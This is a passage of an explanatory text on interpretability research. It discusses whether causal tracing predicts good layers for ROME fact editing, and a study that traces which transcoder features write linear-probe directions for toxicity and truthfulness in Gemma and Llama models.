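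Researchers can also train the search to stay near natural states. *Addressing divergent representations* adds a penalty that pulls each edited state towards the average of real states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. Closeness does not guarantee the right mechanism, so it is best to check the later layers as well.

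### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning when they designed ROME, which edits one MLP weight matrix, and used causal tracing to choose the layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the reasoning on 652 facts known to the model GPT-J. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then edited the fact at each of those layers to insert a false answer.

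At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, the two were almost unrelated. Layer choice alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in how well ROME worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

To give tracing a better chance, the researchers then tested four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. It did comparatively well on Fact Forcing, in which the edit makes the model give the right answer even though noise has corrupted the name in the prompt. Causal tracing does nearly the same thing, but it still added only about 3 points on this problem.

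The ROME figures alone are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, which leaves very little variation for tracing to explain. But the success of the other editing methods varied more, and tracing did not predict it either.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and this seems right. Tracing is used to find which states carry the fact in an ordinary run, and editing to find where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others add. A fact could therefore be in layers 16 to 20 and still be easy to override by editing layer 6.

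So the study undermines a popular way of confirming localisation, though it does not refute localisation itself. In many papers, researchers edit the place their trace identified and treat success as support for the trace. If editing other places works just as well, that success is weak evidence for the location. A researcher who wants to use editing as evidence should also edit places that the trace rules out, and show that this works less well.

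This reading also fits Park and Jo's finding that, in diffusion models, the traced site partly overlaps with the best layers for editing. Tracing may thus identify a useful region for facts in general, even if it cannot identify the best layer for a particular fact.

### What writes the direction a probe reads

The last row of the table requires identifying the steps that write and read a piece of information. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies the steps that write it. Attribution graphs usually trace which internal features raised the score of the next token, but Palit and colleagues trace which features raised a probe's score.

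They first replace each MLP with a transcoder, a model that approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then follow the contributions back from the probe's direction, and build a second graph for the next token from the same prompt. Some features appear in only one of the graphs. The researchers removed each of these groups in turn, and measured the average probe score and how often the next token changed:

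| Model and concept | Score before | Score without probe-only features | Tokens changed | Score without token-only features | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

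In both models, the features that make toxic content readable to the probe are mostly different from those that determine the next token. This separation is less clear for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe's features also changed a quarter of the tokens. In Llama, removing them did not change the probe score at all, so the graph did not identify what writes the probe's direction.

The method makes a clean separation somewhat more likely, because each group contains only features that are absent from the other graph. Removing the features still tests whether the graphs contain features that matter. For toxicity they did, and a probe score alone could not have shown this.

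Palit and colleagues do not show that the model uses the direction. They looked only at the next token, and a model that has detected a toxic quotation might use that information several sentences later, for instance affecting whether it repeats the quotation. Testing this would require generating a full reply with the probe's features removed, then looking for the later attention heads or MLPs through which the removal changes the reply.
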